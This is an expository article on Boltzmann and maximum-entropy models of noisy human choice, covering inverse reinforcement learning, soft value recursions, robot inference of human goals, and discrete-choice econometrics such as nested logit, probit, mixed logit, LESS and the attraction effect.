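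They tested the method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two simulated experts and no human demonstrators. One expert had stopped learning before reaching the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered the rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell. The second expert's errors were systematic, so the method can tolerate some departure from its assumptions, although this expert's planning horizon was only slightly too short.

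### Probabilities for whole trajectories

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the formula to entire trajectories instead of single actions, to learn taxi drivers' preferences from their routes. Suppose a driver's trips contain, on average, a certain number of motorway miles and left turns. Many probability distributions over routes would produce the same averages. The researchers chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow.

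To find it, let f(τ) be the list of features of trajectory τ, such as its miles and turns. The modeller maximises the entropy

−Σ_τ P(τ) log P(τ)

while requiring that the average features match the observed ones and that the probabilities add to one. At the maximum, a small change in any P(τ) that respects these requirements brings no gain. This gives

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + constant = 0

where θ contains one weight for each feature. Solving for P(τ) gives a probability proportional to exp(θ · f(τ)). If the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, this is the Boltzmann formula again:

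P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / Σ_τ′ exp(βR(τ′))

Here R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory. The researchers absorbed β into the weights.

In this derivation the noise represents the modeller's ignorance, since the modeller knows only a few averages and avoids assuming anything else. Trips are independent in the model because no constraint links them. If the modeller had also required the distribution to match how often drivers repeat yesterday's route, today's route would have depended on yesterday's.

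The taxi data came from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, but the model described them with only 22 features, such as road type, speed and the sharpness of turns. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven. The ordinary Q-value version matched 77.3%, and a model that chose the fastest route matched 72.4%.

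The difference in predicted probabilities was larger. The trajectory version gave a typical observed route nearly three times the probability that the Q-value version did. Some of this advantage may arise because the researchers considered only reasonably good routes to save computing time, which left fewer alternatives to share the probability.

An example with three equally good roads from A to B shows why the two versions differ. Roads 1 and 2 share their first stretch and then split, while road 3 is separate from the start. At A, the Q-value version gives half the probability to each of the two first moves, since they have equal value. Roads 1 and 2 share one of those halves, so the three roads get 25%, 25% and 50%. The trajectory version assigns probabilities to complete routes, so each road gets a third. Ziebart and colleagues considered the unequal probabilities a flaw, since routes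 with the same reward should have the same probability. Equal probabilities are less convincing if roads 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they pass.

### The soft recursion

Adding up every trajectory separately is impossible in all but the smallest problems. A person with four choices at each step has more than a trillion possible walks of twenty steps. A recursion avoids listing them all by working backwards from the end.

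Suppose for now that each action a in state s always leads to the same next state, s′. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(β × total reward) over every way of continuing from s. Each continuation begins with some action, and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. The continuations can therefore be grouped by their first action:

Z(s) = Σ_a exp(βr(s, a)) Z(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. At the end of the walk there is no more reward to add, so Z is 1. The computer works backward from there one step at a time, and calculating Z at each state takes only one term per action.

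Z is a sum of exponentials, and taking its logarithm turns it back into units of reward. Define

V(s) = (1/β) log Z(s)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

Then exp(βr(s, a)) Z(s′) equals exp(βQ(s, a)), and the recursion for Z becomes

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(βQ(s, a))

The probability that a trajectory from s starts with action a is that action's share of Z(s):

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

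This differs from the version with ordinary Q-values only in the Q-values themselves. Ordinary Q-values assume perfect behaviour later, so they take V(s) to be the highest Q-value available in s. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the logarithm of the sum as a "soft" maximum, which is why researchers call the Q-values used here soft. As β grows, the soft maximum approaches the ordinary one. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) points out that with the ordinary maximum the procedure becomes value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the best policy.

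In the three-road example, the recursion gives the same probabilities as the trajectory version without listing the routes. Let each road have a total reward of 0 and set β = 1. At the point where roads 1 and 2 split, V is log 2, or 0.69. At A, the shared stretch therefore has a soft Q-value of 0.69 and road 3 has 0. The exponentials of these values are 2 and 1, so the shared stretch gets two-thirds of the probability. That is divided equally between roads 1 and 2, so each of the three roads gets a third.

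V(s) has the same form as U, the value of a whole set of options under Gumbel noise. The economist John Rust's dynamic choice model assumes this noise and leads to the same recursion.

These formulas also assign different values to a future choice. Suppose a person will later reach a fork whose branches have utilities 0 and −1, with β = 1. Ordinary Q-values give the fork a value of 0, because they assume the person will take the better branch. The 2006 model of Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe gives it −0.27, because the person will take the worse branch 27% of the time. The soft value is 0.31, which is higher than the utility of either branch.

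The soft value makes sense if the noise represents needs that the modeller can't see. A commuter who sometimes has to pass a school benefits from having both branches. If the noise represents mistakes, the extra value is harder to justify, because another chance to go wrong doesn't help the commuter.

### When outcomes are partly random

So far the outcome of every action has been certain. The trajectory version can go badly wrong when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a driver can take a main road, which always takes 20 minutes, or a shortcut over a level crossing. The shortcut takes 10 minutes if the barrier is up and 40 minutes if it is down, and each happens half the time. The shortcut therefore takes 25 minutes on average, so a driver who wants the shortest average time should take the main road.

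Let every five minutes subtract one unit of utility. The main road is then worth −4, and the shortcut is worth −2 or −8. The method from 2008 weights each trajectory by the probability of its random outcomes and by the exponential of its reward. At β = 1, the weights are

Main road: exp(−4) = 0.018

Shortcut: ½ exp(−2) + ½ exp(−8) = 0.068

The model predicts the shortcut with probability 0.79 because the exponential gives the fast outcome nearly all the weight in the average. A higher β makes the prediction worse. At β = 3, which should describe a more careful driver, the probability rises above 0.99.

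*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) attributes this kind of error to an assumption that the person can partly influence random outcomes. In the example, the trajectory formula predicts that the barrier is up on 99.8% of the trips that use the shortcut, but it is actually up on half of them. Ziebart and colleagues knew that their formula was an approximation when outcomes are random. They assumed that randomness would have only a limited effect on behaviour and treated movement through the Pittsburgh road network as deterministic.

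A related problem arises if the formula weights trajectories by reward alone and ignores the probabilities of outcomes. Suppose one of two equally fast roads passes an advertising screen that shows either of two pictures at random. The picture makes no difference to the driver, but it turns one trajectory into two. Because the formula gives each trajectory equal weight, it predicts that two-thirds of drivers will take the road with the screen. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the general effect as "bonus entropy" from the environment, which can draw a learned policy towards highly random places.

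Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's method of 2010 corrects both errors. Its central idea is that an action can depend on what has already happened but not on what will happen later. The driver chooses a road before seeing the barrier, so the model must predict that choice without using the barrier's position. The method maximises the entropy of the actions alone, each given only the information available at the time. Researchers call this causal entropy. In the recursion, only the Q-value changes:

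Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The model now averages V over the possible next states, whereas the 2008 algorithm averaged Z. Since V is proportional to the logarithm of Z, a very good outcome no longer dominates the average. The shortcut has a value of −5, compared with −4 for the main road, and the probability of choosing it falls from 0.79 to 0.27.

The two examples separate the three versions of the model:

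| Version | Three equally good roads | Probability of the shortcut at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann over whole trajectories | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.79 |
| Boltzmann over ordinary Q-values | 25%, 25%, 50% | 0.27 |
| Soft recursion with averaged V | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.27 |

The first and third versions are identical when outcomes are certain, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. This may be why writers sometimes confuse them. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) corrects an earlier claim that the plain trajectory formula also solves the causal problem when outcomes are random. The correct solution uses soft Q-values in place of the rewards.

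### Why the likelihood is a product

In all three versions, the probability of the next action depends on the present state and not on how the person got there. This is clear from the formula for the two versions built from Q-values, but it is more surprising for the trajectory version, which seems to describe a person who chooses a complete path at the start.

The recursion shows why it is true there too. With certain outcomes, the probability of each action is exp(β(Q − V)), and Q is the immediate reward plus the V of the next state. Multiply these probabilities along a path, and each V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All of them cancel except the first and the last. The last is zero, so what remains is

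exp(β × total reward) / exp(βV(s_1))

where s_1 is the starting state. This is the trajectory formula. A single random choice of a whole path has exactly the same probabilities as a fresh random choice at every step. This is why, in the example from Laidlaw and Dragan, four days on route A leave the prediction for the fifth day unchanged. With random outcomes, the algorithm from 2008 still gives every state its own fixed action probabilities, so past actions add nothing there either.

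The likelihood of a sequence of actions is therefore a product:

P(actions | goal) = P(a_1 | s_1, goal) × P(a_2 | s_2, goal) × … × P(a_T | s_T, goal)

If outcomes are random, their probabilities also belong in the product, but they are the same for every goal and cancel in Bayes' rule.

Suppose the walker has two possible goals, one 5 metres east and the other 5 metres north. At β = 1, a step east has probability 0.56 if the walker is heading for the eastern goal and 0.18 if they are heading for the northern one, so a robot that sees this step triples the odds of the eastern goal.

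The robot can discard each step after using it. It keeps one number per goal and multiplies each number by a new factor whenever the person moves, so the time per update doesn't grow as the interaction gets longer. This also lets the robot track several values of β at once with little computation.

The present state can include more than position. If the modeller adds the person's speed or previous action, the next action can depend on those too. But each added variable increases the number of states, and the recursion has to calculate a value for every state.

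The model also makes the weights easier to learn. When each action has a certain outcome, the fitting problem in the 2008 paper has no local optima worse than the best solution, so a computer can improve the weights step by step without getting stuck on a poor answer. It compares the features of the observed routes with those the model predicts, and adjusts the weights until they match. About 1,850 taxi trips were enough to fit the weights, which the researchers then tested on 7,403 others.

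Laidlaw and Dragan contrast this with imitation learning, which trains a model to copy people's actions directly. Imitation learning often requires collecting data for a long time where the robot will work, and the result may not transfer elsewhere. A reward function with few weights needs less data and is easier to use in a new setting. If drivers dislike sharp turns, for example, the modeller can apply that knowledge to a city where no one has recorded any trips.

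The soft values have an exact formula when a machine responds linearly to its controls, the disturbances follow a bell curve, and the reward is quadratic. Ziebart and colleagues used this formula in 2010 to learn how to hover a simulated helicopter from five imperfect demonstrations, each 100 time steps long. An earlier method searched for a reward function that would make the demonstrations optimal, and performed poorly because none existed. The new method's controller did at least as well as the demonstrations when measured by the true reward function.

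The researchers made these demonstrations by adding random noise to a good controller's actions, so the errors were close to those the model assumes. A human pilot's errors might not fit that assumption. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart's 2010 thesis, also tested the approach on several weeks of recorded indoor pedestrian movement.

### Shared control

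Fast updates are especially useful when a robot has to help with a movement that a person has already begun. In shared control, a person steers a robot arm, for example with a joystick, and the robot helps complete the movement. If the person might be reaching for either a cup or a bowl, the robot can treat each joystick input as a Boltzmann choice, update the probability that each object is the target, and help more as one becomes likely.

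Laidlaw and Dragan cite Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) and Javdani and colleagues (2015) as successful examples of helping a person reach a goal unknown to the robot. They group this work with systems that need data only from the task in progress, so a person can use such a robot without first providing hours of training examples.

But a joystick can send many readings a second, and the modeller has to decide how many of them count as separate choices. In the walking example, if the modeller divides the same walk into ten-centimetre steps instead of one-metre steps, the four directions have nearly equal Q-values. At β = 1, the probability of a step towards the goal falls from 0.56 to 0.28, so the model predicts almost random movement even though the person is no less rational.

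Raising β to 10 makes the prediction reasonable again, with a probability of 0.54 for each step towards the goal. But the robot now multiplies ten factors for every metre, so one metre of walking east gives odds of about 60,000 to one for the eastern goal over the northern one, compared with three to one for a single one-metre step at β = 1.

The larger figure would be justified if the person made a fresh decision every ten centimetres. If they made one decision and then kept walking, the robot has counted that decision ten times. A β estimated at one sampling rate is therefore unsafe to use at another. If people's errors persist from one reading to the next, faster sampling can make a robot more confident without giving it much new information.

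### Other kinds of feedback

People can also guide a robot without steering it, by comparing two of its movements, pushing its arm aside or telling it what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan argued in 2020 that a robot can interpret many kinds of feedback as Boltzmann choices. The modeller has to specify what else the person could have done and the reward each option would lead to.

Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee over a laptop, and the robot's owner pushes the arm to one side. The options are all the pushes the owner could have made, including no push at all. The utility of each push is the reward of the movement that would follow. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to conclude that the owner probably wants coffee kept away from laptops.

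The model can fail because of the options it lists. If doing nothing counts as a choice, an owner who is looking out of the window appears to approve of the robot arm's path. The robot would need some way to recognise that the owner made no choice.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several extensions of this kind, which apply the formula to direct comparisons, explicitly stated reward functions, whole policies, and spoken or written language. In 2024 they called the formula the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and AI alignment.

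Roboticists were still building on it in 2026. Besides Lu and colleagues' work on supermarket shoppers, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applied the formula to both demonstrations and answers to questions. In one example, someone demonstrates how to carry a coffee mug but neglects the robot's distance from people. The robot identifies the neglected feature and asks the person to choose between two movements that differ in it. It treats each answer as a Boltzmann choice and multiplies the probabilities of all the answers.

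One change to the standard model gives each feature its own β for each question, so the model can represent someone who attends to one feature and ignores another. When the robot tells the person which features to focus on, it sets β to zero for the rest.

In simulations with few questions, focusing on the neglected features improved on the standard method by up to 30.8%. The simulated person also followed the Boltzmann formula, so these tests could not reveal errors caused by the formula. A study with human users, which was a stronger test, found that both the better-targeted questions and the explanations helped the robot learn what people wanted.

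## When options resemble one another

Independence across options fails most clearly when two options are nearly the same. Gerard Debreu made this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. He imagined a choice between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's Eighth Symphony, then added the same symphony with a different conductor. Economists now usually tell the story with buses, as Blavatskyy (2024) does in *Debreu's choice model*.

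Suppose half of a city's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. Nobody cares about the colour, so half the commuters should still drive and the rest should split evenly between the two buses. But under IIA, the odds between the car and the blue bus must stay even. The odds between the two buses are also even because they are equally good, so the model predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option.

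| | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the red bus | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| After it, as one would expect | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| After it, under the Boltzmann model | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the formula were right, a city could raise public transport's share from a half to two-thirds by repainting some of its buses, as Bierlaire points out in the lecture slides *Nested logit*. The formula fails because it draws a separate error for each bus. The two buses share everything the utility leaves out, such as fare, comfort and how often the bus runs, so a commuter who likes the blue bus more than the model predicts will like the red one just as much. Drawing a separate error for the red bus wrongly raises the probability that the commuter prefers one of the buses to the car.

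Assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can also distort forecasts for a new railway, because it implies that the train will take passengers from cars and buses in proportion to their previous shares. A bus is a closer substitute for a train than a car is, so the forecast overestimates how many people will keep taking the bus. IIA may have contributed to the overestimate of bus use that McFadden reported in ACCESS Magazine, though other mistakes could have the same effect.

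### Why average utilities are not enough

McFadden showed that a large class of other formulas has the same fault. In one example, the options are a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. People split evenly between any two of them. With all three on offer, one would expect about half of the people to choose the pony.

A rule that calculates the probabilities from the options' average utilities alone can't give one option a half and the others a quarter each. All three pairs split evenly, so the three averages must be equal, and the rule must give each option a third. This is true for independent normal noise as well as Gumbel noise, so the exponential isn't the cause.

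The psychologist Amos Tversky proved in 1972 that such rules are equivalent to a condition called order independence. Under this condition, if people choose the pony more often than the first bicycle when both are available, they must also choose the pony more often when each is offered separately alongside the same other options. In the example, we expect people to choose the pony half the time and the first bicycle a quarter of the time when all three options are available. But we expect them to choose the pony and the first bicycle equally often when each is offered against only the second bicycle, which violates the condition. To predict these choices, a model needs information about which options resemble each other.

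### Nested logit

The simplest way to add this information is to sort similar options into groups, called nests. In the bus example, one nest contains both buses and the car is on its own. Each bus's error then has two parts, one shared with the other bus and one of its own. The car's error has the same total spread as a bus's.

The choice now has two levels, each with its own coefficient. The coefficient β governs the choice between the car and the nest, and β_bus governs the choice between the buses. To compare the nest with the car, the modeller needs a single utility for the pair of buses. This is the value of a whole set of options that Gumbel noise makes easy to calculate:

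U_bus = (1/β_bus) log(exp(β_bus u) + exp(β_bus u)) = u + (log 2)/β_bus

Here u is the utility of each bus and also of the car. Putting U_bus and u into the Boltzmann formula gives

P(car) = exp(βu) / (exp(βu) + exp(βU_bus)) = 1 / (1 + 2^(β/β_bus))

The ratio β/β_bus lies between 0 and 1, and the correlation between the errors of the two buses is 1 − (β/β_bus)².

| β/β_bus | Correlation between the buses | Car | Each bus |
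|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| close to 0 | close to 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

At a ratio of 1 the model is the ordinary Boltzmann model, and near 0 it gives the expected answer. The ratio is near 0 only when the correlation is very high. Even at a correlation of 0.75, the model removes only about half of the error.

The modeller estimates the ratio from data. Bierlaire estimates it from 2,544 choices among three airline itineraries: a non-stop flight, a flight with one stop on the same airline, and a flight with one stop and a change of airline. The nested model groups the two one-stop flights. Its estimated ratio is 0.55, which implies a correlation of about 0.70 between their noise terms. Adding this one parameter raises the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by about 21. An increase of 2 would have been enough to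 reject the ordinary model at the 5% level.

Nested logit keeps an explicit formula, so a computer can evaluate it quickly. Fitting the model is harder, because estimating both levels together can get stuck on a solution that isn't the best one. Estimating the lower level first avoids some of this difficulty but uses the data less efficiently.

The modeller also has to choose the nests, and each option can belong to only one. The course slides *Generalized Extreme Value Models* give the example of Boston commuters who can drive alone, share a car, take the bus or take the train. The natural nests are private cars and public transport. But sharing a car also resembles taking the bus, since someone else helps decide when to leave. The model can't represent both resemblances. IIA still holds within a nest, so if the railway adds a second, nearly identical train, the red-bus problem returns among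 the public transport options.

### Correlated normal errors

Probit models use normally distributed errors, which can be correlated across options in any pattern. Hausman and Wise (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, derived the correlations from differences in taste among people. For example, if commuters vary in how much they like public transport, the errors for the two buses are positively correlated.

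This has an advantage over nests when the option is new. A modeller who has estimated how much tastes vary can work out a new option's correlations from its attributes, without waiting for anyone to choose it. If an option i has attributes z_ik, and the taste for attribute k has variance σ_k², the covariance that tastes create between options i and j is

Σ_k σ_k² z_ik z_jk

For example, suppose the taste for public transport has variance 9 and every option also has its own independent error with variance 1. The errors of the two buses then have a correlation of 0.9. If the options have equal average utilities, the car's share is about 43% after the red bus is added, compared with 33% with independent errors.

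Hausman and Wise applied their model to people commuting into central Washington, who had three ways to travel, and its predictions differed substantially from those of the ordinary logit model. The independent-noise assumption therefore matters in a real forecast, though the difference doesn't establish which model is more accurate.

The difficulty with normal noise is the computation it requires. Hausman and Wise thought the computation was feasible for four or five options. McFadden had written two years earlier that this kind of model had the greatest potential of those available, if anyone could overcome the computational barriers.

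### Averaging over tastes

Mixed logit combines differences in taste with the convenience of the Boltzmann formula. It assumes that each person follows the formula with their own tastes a, and then averages over the population:

P(i) = ∫ P(i | a) g(a) da

Here P(i | a) is the ordinary Boltzmann probability for a person with tastes a, and g(a) describes how common those tastes are.

Suppose half the commuters value the car 4 units above any bus and the other half value it 4 units below, with β = 1. With only a blue bus, 98% of the car lovers and 2% of the bus lovers drive, or 50% overall. Once the red bus is added, those figures become 96%, 1% and 49%, and each bus gets about 26% of all commuters. Every commuter's choices satisfy IIA, but the population's choices don't, because the red bus draws nearly all its passengers from the blue one.

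McFadden wrote down this form in 1976 but asked whether any plausible g would give a simple formula for the average. Modellers now usually approximate the average by drawing many sets of tastes at random from g, calculating the Boltzmann probabilities for each, and taking the mean. This is slower than nested logit, and the answer depends on the shape they assume for g. The same approach can link one person's repeated choices if their tastes stay fixed from one choice to the next.

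Mixed logit has a weakness that matters for a robot watching one person but not for a transport planner. As the robot learns the person's tastes, the model's average over possible tastes narrows to a single Boltzmann formula, and IIA holds again. If the person is equally likely to choose the car or the bus, the model again predicts that adding a red bus will cut their probability of driving from one half to one third.

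### Elimination by aspects

In 1972, Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, in which a person chooses by discarding options rather than adding up utilities. The person picks one desirable aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. The person then picks another aspect and continues until one option remains.

For the commuter, the important aspects might be the privacy of a car and the freedom to read on a bus, with equal weights. Half the time privacy comes up first, which eliminates both buses. The other half, reading comes up first, which eliminates the car, and the commuter then picks a bus by something trivial such as its colour. The commuter therefore chooses the car with probability 1/2 and each bus with probability 1/4. Adding the red bus doesn't lower the car's probability because privacy and reading each eliminate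 either both buses or neither.

This process avoids the restriction that each option belongs to one nest, because an option can share aspects with many others. But any subset of the options could share an aspect. Ten options have over a thousand such subsets, each with a possible weight, and a modeller has to decide in advance which of them matter.

Blavatskyy addresses Debreu's problem by weakening IIA so that adding a near-copy of one option takes choices from that option alone. The model keeps Luce's formula for pairs but gives different probabilities for three or more options.

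### Paths with many neighbours

A person crossing a room always has near-duplicate paths to choose from, such as one a centimetre to the left, whereas a commuter rarely faces two identical buses. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) argued in *LESS is More* that these near-duplicates make the Boltzmann model a poor fit for movement, because Luce's theory was about distinct options.

Similar paths distort the Boltzmann model's predictions because some paths have more near-duplicates than others, and the model gives each duplicate its own share of the probability. An open area contains many similar paths, but few alternatives resemble a path through a narrow gap between two obstacles, or a motion that takes a robot arm close to its joint limits. The prediction therefore depends partly on how much room there is on each side of an obstacle, even if the person has no preference for open space.

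The researchers' model, LESS, divides the weight of each trajectory by the density of similar ones:

P(τ) ∝ exp(βR(τ)) / D(τ)

D(τ) = Σ_τ′ s(τ, τ′)

The similarity s(τ, τ′) depends on the distance d between the features of the two trajectories, such as their lengths or how close they come to an obstacle. It follows a bell curve:

s(τ, τ′) = (1/(σ√(2π))) exp(−d² / (2σ²))

Suppose one path goes left around an obstacle and three nearly identical paths go right, all with the same reward. The Boltzmann model gives the left path a probability of 1/4. Under LESS, each right-hand path has three times the density of the left one, so its weight is a third as large. The left path then gets a probability of 1/2, and each right-hand path gets 1/6.

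LESS builds on the attribute rule of Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, which resembles elimination by aspects. Under that rule, a person first chooses an attribute by Luce's formula and then chooses among the options that have it. Two trajectories with exactly the same features count as one option and split its probability. LESS extends this to trajectories with similar features.

The bandwidth σ sets how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. If σ is tiny, each trajectory is similar only to itself, and if it is huge, all trajectories are equally similar. In both cases the densities are the same everywhere and LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model, so σ must lie in between for the correction to have an effect.

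Bobu and colleagues chose σ automatically, by taking a sample of possible trajectories and finding the bandwidth that makes the sample most likely under the estimated density:

σ* = argmax_σ Σ_τ log Σ_τ′ s(τ, τ′)

Taken literally, this rule gives no best value of σ, because the inner sum includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as σ shrinks. A modeller has to leave that term out or set a lower bound on σ. The rule also uses only the geometry of the available trajectories, not which paths a person sees as similar. Someone might regard everything to the right of an obstacle as one option, however wide the gap.

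### Testing the idea on people

The researchers tested whether people group similar paths in this way. They recruited 80 participants online and excluded three who failed an attention check. They showed each person a grid with an obstacle in the middle and asked them to choose a short path around it from one corner to another.

The control group could choose a left path, its mirror image on the right, or a longer path through the obstacle, which served as the attention check. In this group, 47.5% chose left. The other group saw the same options plus two more right-hand paths with the same length and number of turns.

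| | Share choosing the left path |
|---|---|
| Control group | 47.5% |
| Boltzmann prediction with three right-hand paths | 23% |
| LESS prediction with three right-hand paths | 47.5% |
| Observed with three right-hand paths | 41% |

The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (χ² = 6.27, p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (χ² = 0.72, p = 0.4). Because a non-significant result can reflect a small sample, the researchers also calculated how large a gap between prediction and behaviour the data could rule out. The data ruled out gaps larger than 0.22 for LESS and 0.39 for Boltzmann, measured as a distance between probability distributions.

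Only 37 people saw the extra paths, and 15 of them went left, which is compatible with a true share of about 26% to 57%. That range includes the LESS prediction, but also many values that would mean people treat the right-hand paths as partly separate.

The tests also treat the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it represents 19 people out of 40. Allowing for the uncertainty in both groups raises the p-value for the difference from the Boltzmann prediction to about 0.08. The result still favours LESS, but it is weaker evidence than the published test suggests.

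Both models gave the three right-hand paths equal probabilities, but participants somewhat preferred the one that stayed longest in the outermost column. When the researchers counted all four paths separately, the Boltzmann model's predictions again differed significantly from participants' choices (χ² = 9.72), while those of LESS did not (χ² = 5.76, p = 0.12).

The study tested the principle of grouping rather than the full model. The researchers set the densities to one on the left and three on the right instead of calculating them from the features of the paths. This is reasonable for such a clear case, but it means the experiment provides no evidence about the method for choosing σ.

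### How crowding changes an inference

Density affects inference as well as prediction. Suppose a robot has to infer which side a person prefers, with the same four paths available. A path on the preferred side has reward 2, any other has reward 0, and β = 1. The two preferences have equal prior probability.

| Path the person takes | Odds for a preference for that side, Boltzmann | Odds, LESS |
|---|---|---|
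| One of the three right-hand paths | 3.3 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| The left path | 16 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |

A robot that uses the Boltzmann model learns too little when a person goes right. If the person prefers the right, the neighbouring paths are attractive too, so the model gives each of them only a modest probability. The robot learns too much when a person goes left, because a preference for the left makes only one path attractive and the model gives that path a higher probability. Bobu and colleagues call these errors under-learning and over-learning. Under LESS, going left and going right are equally strong evidence of the person's preference.

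They tested this with simulated people who demonstrated paths past two objects. The robot had to infer whether it should stay close to each object or keep away from it. For each of eight reward functions, the researchers generated 150 sets of demonstrations from LESS and 150 from the Boltzmann model, for a total of 1,200 sets from each model. The robot assigned more probability to the true reward function when it used the model that had generated the demonstrations. So if people really followed the Boltzmann model, correcting for density would make the inference worse.

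In one set of demonstrations, two of the paths passed close to the lower object and the rest kept well away from it. The two happened to lie in a crowded region, so the Boltzmann robot gave them almost no weight and confidently inferred that the person wanted to avoid both objects. This was correct, but the same procedure would have led to a confident mistake if the two paths had been in the sparse region. The LESS robot remained uncertain between the two explanations.

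A robot may also lack some of the features people use to group paths. To test this, the researchers generated demonstrations from a version of LESS in which similarity also depended on each path's average position, and hid that feature from the robot. The robot still made better inferences with LESS than with the Boltzmann model. The researchers were cautious about this result because a hidden feature that separated all the options would make the person's choices look like Boltzmann choices.

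### The robot arm

In the last experiment, 12 people guided a seven-joint robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug. Their three tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, and away from their own body. The arm has too many possible motions to list, so the robot approximates the sum in the formula with a random sample of them. Its conclusion therefore depends partly on which motions are in the sample.

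The researchers repeated each inference with ten different samples of motions and measured how much the conclusions varied. In the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 motions, but the researchers detected no difference with 300 or 1,000. LESS had a similar advantage in the table task. In the task about the person's own body, the models differed significantly only with 1,000 motions, a pattern the researchers attributed to more ambiguous demonstrations.

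When the robot used all 12 people's demonstrations together, the result reversed, and Boltzmann inference was more consistent than LESS. According to the researchers, at least one of the 12 demonstrations is likely to lie in a sparse region and dominate the Boltzmann inference, so the robot reaches much the same conclusion whichever motions it samples. Such consistency could come from over-learning. Because nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, the experiment measured how stable the conclusions were, not whether they were correct.

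LESS has not replaced the Boltzmann model in robotics. Even *Asking Smarter Questions*, which Bobu co-wrote in 2026, uses the plain Boltzmann formula. Part of the formula's appeal is probably that it needs no similarity measure or bandwidth.

### When an added option helps another

In all the examples so far, a new option reduces the shares of the others, and the dispute is about which lose most. Psychologists have also reported context effects, in which a new option increases the share of an existing one.

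In the attraction effect, people choose an option, called the target, more often when a decoy is added that is clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the target's competitor. For example, a shop might sell a cheap, plain pen and an expensive, elegant one. The decoy could be a pen that costs as much as the elegant one but looks worse. Few people buy the decoy, but it may make the elegant pen look like a good deal. In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when adding a more extreme one makes it the middle choice.

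No random utility model can produce a rise of this kind, however correlated its noise. In these models the person takes the option with the highest total value. If an option has the highest total among three, it also has the highest total among any two that include it. Adding an option can therefore turn a winner into a loser but never a loser into a winner:

P(i, from the larger set) ≤ P(i, from the smaller set)

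Economists call this property regularity. The argument does not depend on the noise being independent or having a particular shape, so it covers nested logit, probit and mixed logit. Elimination by aspects also satisfies regularity. The argument does require that the new option leave the values of the old ones unchanged, which context effects call into question.

LESS can violate regularity, but in the opposite direction from the attraction effect, in which a decoy raises the share of the option it resembles. Suppose a left path and a right path have equal rewards, and a third path lies so close to the right one that the model treats them as near-duplicates. If the third path has a much lower reward, almost nobody takes it, but it still doubles the density on the right and halves the weight of the good right-hand path. The left path's share rises from a half to about two-thirds. This is a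 flaw in the correction, which counts neighbours regardless of how likely people are to choose them.

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982, in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They gave students descriptions of products, such as cars, beers and restaurants, that differed on two attributes. Adding a decoy, an option dominated by the target but not by its competitor, tended to increase the target's share of choices. If only similarity mattered, the decoy would reduce the target's share, because it would compete most with the option it resembles.

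Itamar Simonson and Tversky later ran versions with real goods. In *Choice in Context* (1992), they offered people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. Another group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2% chose it, but 46% took the elegant pen. With roughly a hundred people in each group, this experiment alone can't rule out chance as the explanation for the ten-point gap.

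Their camera experiment shows that a compromise effect can strongly violate IIA while providing little evidence against regularity. People choosing between a $170 camera and a $240 camera split evenly. When a $470 camera was added, the shares were 22%, 57% and 21%, from cheapest to most expensive. The middle camera's seven-point gain is small for samples of this size. But IIA requires the odds between the middle and cheapest cameras to stay the same, and they went from even to more than two to one in the middle camera's favor.

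In 2014, two groups of researchers questioned how general the attraction effect is. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in *The Limits of Attraction* that the effect appeared when tables of numbers described the options, but seldom when people saw pictures or experienced the products directly. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn made 91 attempts to produce it across many kinds of product and found a reliable effect in only 11.

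Huber, Payne and Puto replied that many of these tests lacked the conditions the effect needs. People have to notice that the decoy is worse than the target, and they can't already have a strong preference between the target and its competitor. This is a reasonable defence of the original finding, but it implies that the effect is narrower than textbook accounts suggest.

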